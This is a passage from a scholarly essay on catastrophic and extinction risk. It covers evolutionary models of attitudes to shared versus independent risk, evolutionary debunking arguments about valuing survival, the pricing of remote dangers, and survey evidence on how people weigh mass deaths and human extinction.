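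In their simulations, a population came within a fraction of a percent of the best possible growth when its members' attitudes were spread evenly between indifference to risk and considerably more caution than logarithmic utility implies. If evolution shaped people in roughly this way, both bold and cautious people contribute to the population's growth, and there is no single evolved level of caution for a society to follow.

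Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes a starker example by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, about squirrels that store nuts. A squirrel that gathers enough for a long winter has a 50% chance of surviving the autumn, because gathering is dangerous. One that gathers only enough for a short winter has a 75% chance, but a long winter will kill it. Suppose long winters come once in a hundred years. A type that never prepares for them will die out in the first one, while a type that always prepares will survive but grow slowly. In the fastest-growing type, each squirrel has a 3% chance of preparing for a long winter.

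Selection therefore keeps the number of prepared squirrels small but above zero. Nearly all the squirrels risk death in the winter for an ordinary benefit in the autumn. When the long winter comes, nearly all of them die, and the few that prepared survive and pass on the trait.

### How much extra weight

McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, calculate how much worse a shared risk of death is for a lineage. They follow the carriers of a rare variant of a gene. Some die independently of one another, and occasionally a catastrophe kills a proportion p of them at once. Each death in a catastrophe then slows the growth of the lineage as much as

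−log(1 − p) / p

independent deaths, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Share of carriers a catastrophe kills | Weight of each death |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.01 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 4.7 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 |
| 100% | Infinite |

For example, a catastrophe that comes every 20 years on average and kills 60% of the carriers causes an average death rate of 3% a year, but it slows the lineage's growth as much as an independent death rate of about 4.6% a year.

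McNamara and colleagues also imagine that every carrier must make regular journeys, either alone by car or together on one plane. If the plane is ten times as safe as the car, an individual should always fly, but selection favors flying only nine times in ten, so that a crash never kills all the carriers. They suggest that something similar may explain why many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this switch to driving caused 1,595 additional road deaths.

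They acknowledge an obvious difficulty with this explanation. While a gene variant is rare, the others who carry it are mostly kin, and a modern airliner rarely carries a large share of anyone's close relatives, so its crash is not a shared risk in the relevant sense. Early humans may have faced many dangers that could kill most of a family at once, particularly if few people moved between groups. But people in present-day hunter-gatherer societies often move between groups. If early humans did too, a danger to one group would have been more like an independent risk, though a drought that hit all the groups might still have been a shared one.

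### Sudden disasters and slow changes

The extra caution also depends on how a risk affects growth. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) discusses a result that the economists Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes published in 2013. If a population grows continuously, at a rate of 10% a year in good years and 0% in equally common bad ones, it grows as fast in the long run as one with a steady rate of 5%. A shared risk to the growth rate therefore doesn't slow a lineage's long-run growth if the average rate stays the same.

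This is consistent with the example of the foragers. The shared gamble on 9 offspring or 1 produces the same long-run growth as a certain 3. There seems to be a penalty if we compare that 3 with the gamble's average of 5 offspring, but not if we average continuous growth rates, which also gives a factor of 3.

Robson and Samuelson find that the difference between shared and independent risk generally returns once a model accounts for the effects of age, such as the inability to reproduce before puberty. But selection does not always favor avoiding the shared risk. In their model, rare shifts in everyone's death rate make a population grow faster than it would if the rate stayed at its average.

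The original result seems to hold for catastrophes. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, distinguish variation in birth and death rates from natural disasters, which reduce a population instantly. In their model, selection treats shared and independent variation in those rates alike, but favors less tolerance of disasters. A disaster that kills 60% of a lineage multiplies it by 0.4 at once, so the foragers' arithmetic applies. It might not apply to a decline that took two centuries, because that would work through birth and death rates.

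### Looking for the effect in people

In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an online mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) suggested that Robson's theory might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity* (Robson and Orr, 2021) applies the theory to the stock market, where people invest far less than their caution about other risks would predict. A market crash hurts many investors at once, so an evolved aversion to shared risk may help explain why. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is strong evidence for the theory, because wars and market crashes differ from car accidents in many ways besides being shared.

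An experiment by Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino, described in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025), is closer to the theory. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. Subjects earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Stacking 25 boxes maximized expected earnings, but subjects who played alone stacked 19.5 on average.

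In another version, the subject's choice also applied to 30 other people, who all faced the same laser. This did not change the subject's own odds, but subjects took slightly less risk. They might have disliked gambling with other people's money, so Oprea and Robalino also let subjects choose only for themselves while sharing the laser with 30 others. They again took less risk. The extra caution disappeared when the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so that the laser tended to hit that stack when it missed the others.

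The effect was real but small. If people value x dollars at xʳ, an r of 1 means indifference to risk and a lower r means more caution. Subjects who played alone had an r of about 0.74, and choosing for the group lowered it by about 0.01, similar to the difference between men and women. In the simplest evolutionary model, an r of 0.74 for independent risks would fall to zero, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, if the whole population shared the gamble. Nobody should expect the full effect from thirty-one people in a laboratory, but the experiment still gives little reason to think that people evolved a strong dread of shared risk as such. Most surveys also find no special aversion to many deaths at once.

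### Disasters that spare no type

The mathematics describes competition between types. A type loses ground if a disaster kills its members and spares its rivals. If a disaster leaves the same fraction k(s) of every type alive, each type's contribution in that state becomes

log[k(s) r(s)] = log k(s) + log r(s).

The term log k(s) is the same for every type, so it does not affect which type wins. Robson and Robalino obtain the same result in a model with several age groups, where a catastrophe that strikes all ages and types equally does not change the trade-offs that selection favors.

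They also cite genetic evidence that a little under a million years ago the human ancestral population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 and stayed there for about 100,000 years. Even a catastrophe on that scale would have favored caution only if cautious individuals were more likely to survive it.

The cancellation is a serious problem for applying the argument to technology. Suppose that careful animals leave 5 offspring each, and reckless ones use a dangerous tool that lets them leave 6. As long as any animal uses the tool, each generation has a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 99% of both types. Whether or not the disaster happens, the ratio of reckless to careful animals grows by a factor of 6/5 each generation, so the reckless ones eventually replace the careful ones. The population then grows by a factor of only about 3.8 per generation in the long run, compared with 5 if no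 animal had used the tool. Selection likewise favors people who take the risk when a technology endangers everyone, including those who refuse to use it.

Past catastrophes may even have made people care less about the future. Robson and Robalino use birth rates among the Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived by hunting and gathering, to estimate that a human population would grow by about 5.5% a year if nobody died before the end of their fertile years. Actual long-run growth must have been close to zero. Ordinary deaths of about 2% a year, plus a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that only 3% of people survived, would account for the difference. In their model, selection then favors people who discount the future by 5.5% a year, although each person's yearly risk of death is only about 3%. The descendants of people who survived many catastrophes may therefore be too impatient to pay to prevent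 the next one.

Natural selection can enforce absolute caution about extinction only if another type survives to take over. Under the formula, extinction seems to be the one risk that is never worth taking, for the same reason that a gambler with logarithmic utility never risks losing everything. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, a paper on worm development, accordingly states that when all risk is shared, a decision that risks the population's extinction is never optimal, however large the potential benefit. But if all humans die, no cautious humans remain for selection to favour, and the extinction of humanity cannot have shaped the preferences of anyone now alive.

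### Growth as a goal

Even where selection favours caution, that gives no reason to be cautious unless someone wants what selection promotes. Robson's example shows how little the growth of a genetic type may matter to its members. Suppose a government could give its citizens either a shared gamble, in which everyone gets 9 units of income or everyone gets 1, or independent gambles, in which each person gets 8.5 or 1. Everyone has better prospects with the shared gamble. That genes spread faster under the independent gambles is not a good reason to refuse it, though there may be others, such as the difficulty of helping anyone when the whole country is poor.

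Relative success is no more attractive as a goal. McNamara showed that selection in effect gives extra weight to bad times, because an offspring born then makes up a larger share of the next generation. Someone whose goal was relative success would rather have one child while the neighbors had none than nine children while everyone else had nine. Such a person would be cautious about falling behind others, which has little to do with pity for the victims of a catastrophe.

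The theory also doesn't supply a general rule for rational choice. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that an investor should maximize the geometric mean return only if their utility is logarithmic. According to the paper, there is a much stronger reason to use the geometric mean in biology, where it describes which types come to dominate.

The strategy that gives the fastest long-run growth can also differ from the one that gives the best chance of survival. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* includes an example from earlier work with two habitats. In the poor but stable one, a population shrinks by 2% every generation. In the richer one, it grows by 20% two-thirds of the time and shrinks by 30% the rest of the time. Long-run growth is fastest when about 80% of the offspring go to the richer habitat. Yet after 100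 generations, a population following this strategy has about a 14% chance of being smaller than one that stayed in the stable habitat. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a dangerously small population over that period might reasonably choose the stable habitat.

Some people care so much about their descendants that they might want their lineage to grow as fast as possible in the long run. They should put the extinction risk first among the four risks, since extinction would end every lineage. The other three are almost equal. The mass-death risk would kill 2.5% of the world's population, so if the victims came at random from everywhere, its expected toll of 200 deaths would count as about 203. But if the lineage lived entirely in the United States and the disaster killed two-thirds of the people there, the same toll would count as about 330.

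A disaster that left only 8,000 people alive, one in a million, would multiply the weight of each death by about 14. That figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes that enough carriers survive for their individual luck to average out, and a lineage reduced to a handful of people could be wiped out by an ordinary accident. Still, the weight stays finite as long as anyone in the lineage survives. A person who followed the squirrels' example would therefore not need to oppose the dangerous technology if they could keep a few relatives in a shelter that was certain to outlast the disaster.

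## Whether evolutionary explanations discredit intuitions about catastrophe

Natural selection may have given people a slight dread of shared risks because the dread helped some genes to spread. If so, people would feel it even if shared risks were no worse than other risks. Someone who learns this might reasonably trust the feeling less. This reasoning is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. One can make similar arguments against the feeling that remote disasters aren't worth worrying about and against the belief that survival is good.

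Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, lays out the general form:

1. People believe something about value because of an intuition, and evolution explains why they have that intuition.
2. Evolution does not track the truth about value.
3. So they are not justified in believing it.

Kahane's simplest example of debunking, which doesn't involve evolution, is a doting mother who would admire her son just as much however he behaved. Her admiration is poor evidence that he behaves well, though he may do so. A debunking argument therefore never shows that a belief is false. It also fails if people have independent reasons for the belief, so it works best when they can say only that the belief seems right. Many people who say that human extinction would be terrible are in that position.

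The second premise assumes that there are truths about value that our evolved intuitions could get wrong. Hans Jonas believed in such truths, since he held that humanity ought to exist whatever anyone wants. The argument therefore threatens his view, but not Dearnaley's advice, which begins "if you want humanity to survive" and so does not depend on such truths.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) applies the argument to every judgment about value. She uses it against realism, the view that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes.

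The first item on Street's list of widely shared judgments is that people have a reason to do what promotes their survival. Her explanation starts from the effect of such judgments on reproduction. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs and seek out predators. Long before any creature could put the thought into words, selection favored those that felt drawn to whatever kept them alive. It shaped these basic tendencies directly and people's considered judgments only indirectly, since culture and reflection also had a large influence. Even so, if humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would probably look very different.

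A realist then has to say how evolution is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, evolved values could be correct only by luck, like a drifting boat that happens to reach Bermuda. One could object that people can correct their values through reflection. Street replies that people can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, which evolution has also shaped.

Alternatively, the realist can say that ancestors who grasped truths about value had more descendants. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. In her view, caring about survival led our ancestors to respond to danger in useful ways, just as a reflex makes people pull their hands away from a hot surface. That explains why people care about survival whether or not survival is valuable, so the claim that it is valuable adds nothing to the explanation.

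Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken. She attributes that conclusion to realism, prefers constructivism, and does not conclude that survival is worthless.

### Where debunking stops

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use debunking more selectively. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would refuse to push someone into its path to save five. Greene suggests that people evolved a strong aversion to close-range violence, which is ancient, but no comparable aversion to killing someone by pulling a lever. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has been available. Both think this supports utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce. One could try to debunk the intuition in Hansson's gas leak example in the same way, by attributing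 the reluctance to send a repairman to almost certain death to an evolved aversion to harming someone nearby.

Kahane doubts that the debunking can be limited to our indifference to distant suffering. Greene asks whether people can comfortably ignore distant children just because evolution left them unmoved by distant suffering. An egoist could equally ask why people should make sacrifices just because evolution left them moved by suffering nearby. So the evolutionary history gives no more support to caring about everyone than to caring about no one.

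Singer answers that selection would not have favored impartial concern for everyone, so that concern must come from reason. Kahane replies by imagining a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. Stopping at the fence would be arbitrary, but if counting grass is pointless, counting all the grass in the world is pointless too. Likewise, if evolution discredits concern for one's relatives, extending that concern to strangers doesn't justify it. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) argues against Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek that either their argument against partiality also undermines the conviction that suffering is bad, or that conviction can be defended and their argument against partiality fails.

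Concern for humanity is in a similar position, because it seems to extend narrower evolved drives. So an evolutionary explanation could still discredit the belief that humanity should survive, even though selection did not produce that belief directly.

Kahane thinks the global argument is incomplete, because people's values differ too much for evolution to explain them all, and a partial influence should lower confidence only in proportion. But he thinks that if debunking works at all, it will apply to very many beliefs, and that beliefs about pleasure and pain are among the easiest to debunk.

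### Why people overlook the largest dangers

People who favor calculation over feeling can also appeal to evolution. For most of human history, people lived in small groups, and nobody could kill a million people or needed to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. If modern people feel little about remote and enormous dangers, that may be because human feelings evolved under those conditions.

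The evolutionary story is plausible, but writers on the neglect of catastrophes can explain much of that neglect without it. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Richard Posner asks why governments had done so little to prepare for a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean in 2004. A disaster that comes once a century on average has about a 4% chance of coming during a four-year term, so a politician who ignores it will probably never suffer for it. Posner adds that officials have limited attention and ignore whatever falls below some threshold, and that small countries hope large ones will pay. Only the point about attention concerns a limit of the human mind. Even so, Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate* quotes him as saying that poor choices do not show that people are irrational, "only that human mental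 capacity is limited".

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". When herders overgraze a shared pasture, they can see it getting worse and agree on limits. A rare catastrophe may give no such warning. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), he gives three causes of this neglect. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember an extinction. They grow numb as the number of victims rises. And the threat of punishment does little to deter people if the disaster they cause would also destroy the courts.

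The first of these causes supports a debunking argument that requires no moral philosophy. Suppose someone feels that a new technology cannot destroy humanity because nothing ever has. They would feel just as safe if the risk were one in a hundred as if it were one in a billion, because nobody is around to have the feeling after an extinction. The feeling is therefore almost no evidence of how large the risk is. This argument is about a factual belief, so it doesn't bear on whether survival is good.

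Numbness is harder to debunk because it affects a belief about value, namely how much worse 200 million deaths are than 200. Anyone who calls the feeling mistaken must already have a view about how bad the deaths are. The obvious view is that the last victim loses as much as the first. That is a good reason to call the numbness mistaken, but it assumes that each death is bad, which selection would have led people to believe whether or not it was true. If the global argument succeeded, it would discredit both the numbness and the belief that each death is bad, and calculating the total harm depends on that belief.

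Feelings can also exaggerate danger. Wiener's 2005 review of Posner's book *Catastrophe* mentions research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others in which people sometimes neglected routine risks and overstated rare, dreaded ones. So showing that feelings about risk are unreliable gives no general reason for more caution.

### Enoch's reply and what it assumes

Someone who wants to discredit the neglect of catastrophes but still believe that survival is good needs to defend that belief. The best-known defense is David Enoch's, in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). According to Enoch, realists must explain why people's beliefs about value match truths that do not depend on those beliefs. He also holds that these truths do not cause anything, so they cannot have caused the beliefs.

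Two things can match without either influencing the other if something else explains both. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, gives an example. You tell a friend that you intend to stay home sick tomorrow, the friend believes you, and you stay home. Your intention explains both the friend's belief and the fact that makes it true, and the belief didn't cause you to stay.

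In Enoch's explanation, survival does the job of the intention:

1. Survival, or whatever promotes it, is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection pushed people toward valuing what promotes survival.
3. So selection pushed people toward valuing things that are at least somewhat good.

For example, pulling a child away from a leopard keeps the child alive. This explains why creatures that felt they should do it left more descendants. If survival is good, it also helps to explain why they really should do it. So the feeling could match the moral truth without anyone having perceived that truth.

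Enoch needs only a weak version of the first premise. It can hold even if survival is good only because it makes other goods possible, and even if the survival of some especially evil creature is bad. He also doesn't need people's moral beliefs to match the moral truths perfectly, since realists agree that people make many moral mistakes and that reasoning can correct some of them. He admits it is lucky that what evolution favors is good, but this is one piece of luck rather than a separate one for every true belief. He is also not sure that evolution could have favored anything else.

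Street objects that explanations like Enoch's are "trivially question-begging". We can explain why eyesight is reliable by noting that creatures who failed to notice large objects bumped into them or got eaten. But it would be useless to argue that there is a table here, that evolution gave us the ability to see it, and that this ability must therefore be reliable. Street thinks Enoch's explanation resembles the useless one, because it assumes that a value evolution gave people is correct and then concludes that evolution led people to correct values.

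*Moral lottery* (2011) quotes another version of Street's objection. There are countless coherent systems of values, and insisting that your own is a true one, with no independent reason to think so, is like insisting that you have won the New York Lottery. The comparison depends on the odds. People know that any given ticket will almost certainly lose because they know how lotteries choose winners. Nobody has a similar reason to think that a system of values that recommends agony is as likely to be true as one that condemns it.

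Berker accepts that the circularity is a serious problem, but argues that it has little to do with evolution, because no one can show that their most basic ways of thinking are reliable without using them. He adds that Street's own view also faces the problem. If a person's reasons depend on that person's values, it is easy to see why people are often right about their own reasons, but much less clear why they would be right about anyone else's. A regulator deciding how much danger other people should face needs to know about those people's reasons, so giving up realism doesn't help much with decisions about catastrophic risk.

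Whether the circularity matters also depends on the purpose of the first premise. It gives people who doubt that survival is good no reason to change their minds. The dying man of ninety could grant that *if* humanity's survival is good, evolution helped people to notice, and then deny that it is good. The premise is useful to people who already think survival is good and worry that evolution makes it mysterious how they could be right. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune 2011) makes the "if" explicit by arguing from both possibilities. If a certain claim about value is true, realists can answer one half of Street's dilemma, and if it is false, they can answer the other. So in Skarsaune's view the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts about moral knowledge that realists already faced.

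The premise that survival is "at least somewhat good" is also very weak, since it would be true if an extra year of life were worth slightly more than nothing. And it concerns the survival of individuals and their offspring, which is the kind that selection favors. Even if Enoch is right, his reply doesn't establish that humanity's survival is good, let alone how much a society should give up for it.

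Enoch's explanation makes it easier to defend debunking some evolved intuitions while keeping others. If evolved intuitions are reliable because they helped people to survive, they should be most reliable about the dangers that used to kill people, such as predators and hunger. That reason for trusting them does not apply to an engineered virus. So someone who accepts Enoch's explanation can keep the belief that survival is good and still distrust their own indifference to a vast new risk. A constructivist can reach the same position more directly, because someone who values survival deeply has a reason to correct any indifference that conflicts with it. Kahane could still ask why the value of survival should be exempt from debunking when other evolved values are not. The only answer seems to be that every argument about value has to start from some assumption, and that few assumptions are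 harder to give up than this one.

In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson answers Street's criticism of naturalists like Sturgeon and holds that people know many truths about what they ought to do. Clarke-Doane replies in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) that even if they do, knowing such a fact "does not settle what to do". This resembles Moore's open question argument, but concerns decisions rather than definitions. On this view, a government could know that it ought to prevent a catastrophe and still have to decide whether to prevent it. But the same would be true of anything else it ought to do, so the point gives no special reason to take risks with survival.

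### Trusting feelings or trusting principles

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that people who study risk are too quick to treat emotions as errors. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), she argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice morally important features of a risk. Someone who feels indignant about a factory's fumes may have noticed the kind of unfairness that Hansson argues a total leaves out. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, but thinks people can correct them through reflection that itself involves emotion, such as imagining how the risk looks to somebody else.

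Debunking arguments do not refute this. Indignation may have evolved to stop others from taking advantage of us, which is a reason to expect it to detect fairly well when they do. But nothing in this history suggests that it can measure how large a danger is. A person can be rightly indignant about a danger imposed without consent and have no idea whether the chance of death is one in a thousand or one in a billion. *Fast and slow thinking in the face of catastrophic risk* argues that people should not rely on "desensitized feelings" about disasters that threaten millions. It recommends slow and careful thinking, and laws and institutions that make people act on their considered values. Roeser would presumably reply that those values came partly from feelings. Both could be right, because feelings can identify what is at stake even though estimating the size of the danger takes arithmetic.

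In a 2013 doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future, Nick Beckstead argues for trusting moral intuitions less in general, because past societies found appalling practices acceptable, psychologists have found many biases in intuitive judgment, and some deeply held moral convictions contradict one another. Beckstead compares moral theory to fitting a curve to data. The noisier the instrument, the more a scientist should prefer a simple curve that misses some points to one that passes close to all of them. If intuitions are noisy, a few counterexamples should not be enough to reject a general principle.

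Suppose a principle implies that 200 million deaths are a million times as bad as 200, but someone intuits that they are only a thousand times as bad. If the principle and the intuition deserve equal weight, a natural compromise is the geometric mean, about 32,000 times as bad. If the principle deserves nine times as much weight as the intuition, the compromise rises to about 500,000. In Sunstein's example, the one in a million chance of losing 200 million people would then be half as bad as 200 certain deaths, up from about 3% as bad. On this approach, a debunking argument reduces the weight of an intuition without eliminating it, which fits Kahane's point about lowering confidence in proportion.

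Choosing the principle is difficult. "Add up the expected deaths" and "never risk extinction" are both simple and general. Many people reject the first because it would allow a tiny risk of extinction for a slight economic gain. The second can seem absurd because it would let a one in a trillion chance of extinction block a useful technology. If evolution left people unable to think about tiny probabilities, both reactions are suspect, and their origin gives no reason to prefer either.

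### Putting a price on a remote danger

Posner's calculations show how much a debunked intuition can matter. Economists estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If someone would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the implied value is $7 million, the median estimate for American workers in their prime. For extinction, Posner used only $50,000 a life. According to Wiener, he chose this figure because he assumed people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events, though he recognized that they might be wrong to ignore them. He wanted to show that precautions were worthwhile even at such a low value. Counting 6 billion living people and 6 billion future ones, he put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion.

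If each life is valued at the discounted $50,000, removing a one in 40 million chance of extinction is worth $15 million. Preventing 200 certain deaths, at the ordinary $7 million each, is worth $1.4 billion, so a government should give that far higher priority. But if people's disregard of remote dangers is simply a mistake, the discount has no justification. At $7 million a life, removing the extinction risk is worth $2.1 billion and should take priority over preventing the 200 deaths.

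An explanation of why people ignore remote dangers is therefore a good reason to doubt the $50,000 figure, but it is not evidence for the $7 million figure. Economists infer the $7 million from how people respond to risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and those responses also come from an evolved attitude to death. A government that wanted a price independent of evolved attitudes would have nothing to base it on.

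## Whether people give catastrophes extra weight

If a government cannot find a price for remote dangers that is independent of its citizens' feelings, it could ask them how heavily they want catastrophes to count. Most surveys suggest that people do not give catastrophes extra weight beyond the expected number of deaths, although those who argue that survival matters to humanity usually expect them to. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies in which people made choices about risks to other people's lives. People mostly accepted the more catastrophic option in 13 of them and mostly avoided it in three. The other three results were mixed.

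### Deaths in one accident or in many

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programs to fight it. Under one program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. The expected toll is 400 either way, and 78% chose the gamble. A second group chose between the same programs, described as saving 200 people for certain or having a one in three chance of saving all 600. In that group, 72% chose the sure option, which avoids the risk of losing all 600.

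Since the outcomes are identical, many people must have been responding to the wording. The political scientist James Druckman later tried a version that mentioned both the lives saved and the deaths. People who read it were divided fairly evenly, with 43% choosing the sure option. That option got 68% when he mentioned only lives saved and 23% when he mentioned only deaths.

Baruch Fischhoff, another psychologist, thought that deaths were the natural way to describe such choices. In 1983 he varied the number of deaths, from 100 to 100,000, and their probability. At least 70% of people chose the gamble in every version. Cass Sunstein worried that people would give the lowest priority to his one in a million chance of 200 million deaths. Rheinberger and Treich list the answers to a ranking question Sunstein asked as catastrophe accepting too.

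A choice between certain deaths and a gamble doesn't only test how people feel about catastrophes, because anyone who picks the certain deaths condemns somebody. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes avoided this problem in a 1995 study of the London Underground. They asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought so, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Asked about a safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on large accidents. Stefánsson's question about the Kaprun fire is very similar, and we might expect people in a country that goes into mourning after a train fire to say that the single accident is worse.

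The three results that show aversion to catastrophes are not especially strong. In one study, 100 of 118 people would rather sacrifice one anonymous person than let each of 100 people face an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the risk. The second study surveyed 22 senior French officials who were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their jobs. In the third, which was about nuclear power, people paid attention to how many people an accident would kill and neglected how unlikely it was.

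All of these choices were hypothetical, and few people have ever had to allocate deaths on behalf of a society. Researchers also usually told participants to ignore the cost of each option. Most of the questions put fewer than 1,000 lives at risk, and only Sunstein's question in the table involves more than 100,000. The answers are reasonable evidence of how people weigh train crashes and chemical plant accidents, but weak evidence of how they weigh the end of civilization.

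### Reasons for accepting the larger accident

Some of the 13 results probably have little to do with catastrophes. In another of Keller and Sarin's questions, 100 islanders are susceptible to a fatal disease and there isn't enough serum to protect them all fully. If everyone gets the same dose, each has a 10% chance of dying. If the 50 northerners get all the serum, their risk is 5% and the southerners' is 15%. Ten people are expected to die in both cases, and 52 of 53 respondents chose equal doses. Equal doses are technically more catastrophic because they spread the possible death tolls more widely, but nobody would notice the difference between a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths and one of 2.96. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

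Views about blame may also affect how much weight people give to large accidents. In research on road accidents, people told Rheinberger that the authorities should be held responsible for many small accidents, whereas rare large ones were a matter of chance. That is a poor reason for neglecting large accidents, because a rare accident can be as preventable as a common one.

People's feelings about a technology also affect how they weigh catastrophes. They dread nuclear accidents, which they can't control, and worry less about road accidents, which they think they can. That could explain why the nuclear study found aversion to catastrophes and Rheinberger's road studies found the opposite. Familiarity with particular death tolls also affects people's choices. Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara changed people's answers to the disease problem by showing them different patterns of death tolls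 beforehand.

People who gamble for money tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, which should have made rare disasters more frightening and pushed the results toward aversion to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich think something stronger probably outweighed this tendency.

In experiments with real money, people seem to mind a loss less when others share it. Participants in one study would pay more to insure against independent losses than against losses that would hit everyone together. The evolutionary theory of shared risk would lead us to expect the opposite, though losing money in a laboratory is very different from losing relatives.

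### Numbness to large numbers

The most direct explanation is that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. People can easily tell one candle from two but not 100 from 101, and Paul Slovic and other psychologists think people respond to deaths in much the same way. They call this psychophysical numbing.

In a 1997 paper, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk, which works out to about $1,100 and $100 per life. By these medians, an institute that saved 10,000 people would deserve the grant only in the first case, although the people it saved would gain just as much in the second.

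Later work by Daniel Västfjäll and others suggests that people find it less satisfying to help those they can save when they think about those they can't. In some cases, the value people put on saving an additional life may even become negative.

Numbness leads almost automatically to catastrophe acceptance. If 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100, then a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths feels like a smaller risk than a 10% chance of 100, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Rheinberger estimated from choices about road safety that the badness of d deaths grows roughly as d^0.84, which makes an accident that kills 100 people about 48 times as bad as one that kills one. On this curve, a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths is only 11% as bad as 200 certain deaths, and a one in 40 million chance of extinction is only 6% as bad as those 200 deaths. These percentages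 are not reliable measurements, because the curve comes from questions about a few road deaths a year. But they show how a mild numbness that hardly affects decisions about roads could lead a society to ignore its largest dangers.

### The last fifth of humanity

Extinction might be an exception, since it would destroy the future as well as the people now alive. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a version of Parfit's comparison. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the first (between no catastrophe and 80% dying) or the second (between 80% and 100% dying). They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

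Other participants answered altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a short text that reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the fourth, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or depression.

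| Version | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Oxford students gave similar answers. In the original version, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% in the version where the future was very good. Of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even when the question didn't mention the future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think first of the victims and overlook what would come later. They warn that answers to the original question may not be people's considered views, and note that those who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

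The question also sets a high bar for calling extinction uniquely bad, because the first 80% of deaths are four times as many as the last 20%. A person has to count each of those last deaths as more than four times as bad as each of the others. Someone who counted them as three times as bad would give extinction a good deal of extra weight and still answer with the majority.

It is also hard to say which version best shows what people think. The reminder corrects an oversight, but it draws attention to only one side of the comparison, and no version reminded people how much the victims would suffer. Responses to the version with a very good future show that most people would agree with Parfit if they shared his hopes, but in a separate American survey by the same researchers, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The version with the reminder probably comes closest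 to an informed judgment, and on that version the British public is evenly divided.

### A priority, but not the highest one

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two-thirds said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. When the survey asked Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments. But when another group ranked extinction against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

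People did not think extinction was very unlikely, so that cannot explain why they ranked preventing it low. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. A 5% chance means about 400 million expected deaths among people alive today. Yet the median American said the probability would have to reach 30% before prevention became the top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

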